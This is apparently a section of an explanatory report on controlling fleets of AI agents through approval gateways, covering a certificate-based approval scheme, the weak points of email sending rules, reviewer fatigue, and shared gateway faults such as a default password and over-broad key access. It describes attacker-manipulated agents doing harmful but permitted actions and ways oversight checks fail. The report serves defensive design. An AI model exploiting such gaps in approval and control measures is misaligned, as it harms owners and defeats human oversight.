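He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose approving each consequential action before it happens. They designed the system for agents that manage cloud computers, where an agent might open a firewall or export a database. The agent has no credentials for making changes and can only make proposals:

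1. A compiler turns the proposal into a contract, a structured record of the action, its target, the conditions it requires and how to undo it.
2. The system collects evidence, such as server measurements and an incident ticket, and computes a hash of it.
3. A scoring program rates the consequences. It considers how much the action could affect, any extra privileges, the sensitivity of the data, how hard the action is to reverse, and how uncertain the evidence is.
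4. The score determines the checks. A minor action needs only an automatic policy check, while a serious one needs votes from several independent validators and signatures from people. The system forbids some actions outright.
5. If the proposal passes, the system signs a certificate that covers this contract and this evidence for a limited time.
6. A broker, the only component with the power to act, verifies the certificate. It also checks that nobody has revoked it and that the situation hasn't changed too much since approval. Then it acts and records the outcome.

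For an email assistant, the contract could name the recipient and include a hash of the message and its attachment. A person who approved sending an invoice to Dana Reed would then have approved only that invoice, sent to that address. If a faulty connector later changed the address, the broker would block the email.

He and Yu give a short proof that an agent can't act without a certificate, provided that the target systems accept changes only from the broker. This condition is again complete mediation, which the certificate itself can't ensure.

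In a small test, they wrote 500 contracts, had three engineers label the correct decision for each, and ran the set five times on one workstation with simulated cloud services. The simplest approval took a median of 1.84 milliseconds, and approval by a panel of three validators took 185 milliseconds. The scoring program chose the same kind of check as the engineers 96.8% of the time. The prototype admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%, which is ten actions if the rate refers to all 2,500 attempts.

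The speed is encouraging, since a fifth of a second hardly matters for an email. The 0.4% is harder to interpret, because the published results give no such rate for the alternatives and the contracts included no email. But it does show that a valid certificate proves that the checks were passed, and some of those checks are judgments that can be wrong. Koch, who proposes a related scheme for software and hardware engineering, distinguishes whether an action was allowed, whether it happened, whether somebody observed the result, and whether the result was acceptable. Koch also states that tests of the scheme aren't evidence of safety in production.

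### Harmful messages that follow the rules

NanoClaw's developers acknowledge that, even within their limits, an agent manipulated by an attacker can do anything it is permitted to do. It can post the attacker's text to a team channel it serves, destroy files in its workspace or spend money through a service it is allowed to use.

Email rules have the same weakness:

| Rule in all 1,000 assistants | What it prevents | What it still allows |
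|---|---|---|
| Send only to approved recipients | Mail to a stranger's address | A confidential file sent to the wrong client |
| Send at most 20 messages a day | A sudden flood of mail | Twenty harmful messages every day |
| Delete at most three messages an hour | The loss of a whole mailbox overnight | The loss of the one message that mattered |
| Never delete anything | Any deletion | A false reply to an important message |

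The invoice sent to Dana Reid would probably have passed all four rules, because a former client may well be on the approved list. The gateway can compare an address with a list, but it cannot determine which Dana the owner meant. A second language model could read the owner's request and check whether the recipient makes sense. That might catch many mistakes, but it would bring back a component that is right only most of the time, so the argument would no longer give a guarantee.

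OneCLI also applies volume limits to each agent separately, so a cap of 20 messages a day still lets a fleet of 1,000 agents send 20,000. An attack that gets every agent to send one plausible, harmful message to an approved contact would stay far below that cap.

Narrowing an agent's permissions helps more than writing clever rules for it. An assistant that only summarises mail should have no means of sending it. Anthropic writes in an engineering article that developers can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to a live system. NanoClaw's developers advise against letting an agent that talks to strangers share a workspace with one that has valuable credentials. However, narrower permissions limit what an assistant can do, and owners often want one because it can act.

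### Too many approvals

Asking a person to approve every message seems to fill the gap only if the person reads each request, since a person can tell the two Danas apart. He and Yu expect tired reviewers to approve requests without looking, though they didn't measure how often this happens. Frequent requests may also lead people to avoid approvals altogether, as in the single anecdote of the OpenClaw owner who went back to an older version to escape the daily approvals.

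Suppose an assistant sends ten emails a day, its owner approves each one, and one in 10,000 is harmful. The owner will see a harmful email about every 1,000 days, after approving thousands of good ones, and by then will probably no longer be reading carefully. If one administrator approved the mail of all 1,000 assistants in a company, checking 10,000 emails a day at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. He and Yu's prototype needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a system that asked about everything, but the same reduction here would still leave almost nine hours of work a day.

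When the gateway supplies a summary, NanoClaw's card shows labelled fields that explain the request. Otherwise the administrator sees little more than the type of request and the web address it is going to, which isn't enough to judge an email. OneCLI holds a request for up to five minutes and then refuses it. Refusing is the safe choice, but an owner whose assistant works at night will wake up to a list of failures and may turn approvals off.

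It would be better to ask only about unusual events, such as the first message to a new recipient or an attachment from a private folder. Adding someone to the approved list deserves the most attention, because every later message to that person relies on that decision.

### A fault in every gateway

Putting the same component in front of every assistant makes the assessor's work manageable, but one mistake in that component weakens all of them. Releasebot's copy of the November release notes includes fixes for two such mistakes. Local installations of OneCLI's database had all used the same default password. And until owners upgraded the gateway, each new group of agents could receive every stored key, though it needed only the one for its model.

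Neither fault involved generated code. An assessor could have read all 1,000 connectors and found nothing, even though agents had access to keys they didn't need. This is a good reason to spend much more effort on the gateway than on any single connector, and to have outsiders attack it regularly.

These repairs are easier than repairs to connectors because one correction fits every copy, but it may not be installed automatically. NanoClaw's updater, for example, doesn't change the database password, so each owner has to run a separate command to change it. The fleet's developers need to know which owners have done so.

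A faulty update could remove a limit from the whole fleet in one day. The developers could install each new version on 50 assistants first, repeat the test with the unapproved address, and continue only if the gateway still blocks it. They could also run OneCLI on half the fleet and Iron Proxy on the other half, so that a programming mistake in one would reach only 500 assistants. But the assessor would then have two gateways to examine, and the Knight–Leveson experiment showed that separate authors can make the same mistake. If the developers misunderstood what the owners wanted and wrote the wrong rule, both gateways would enforce it.
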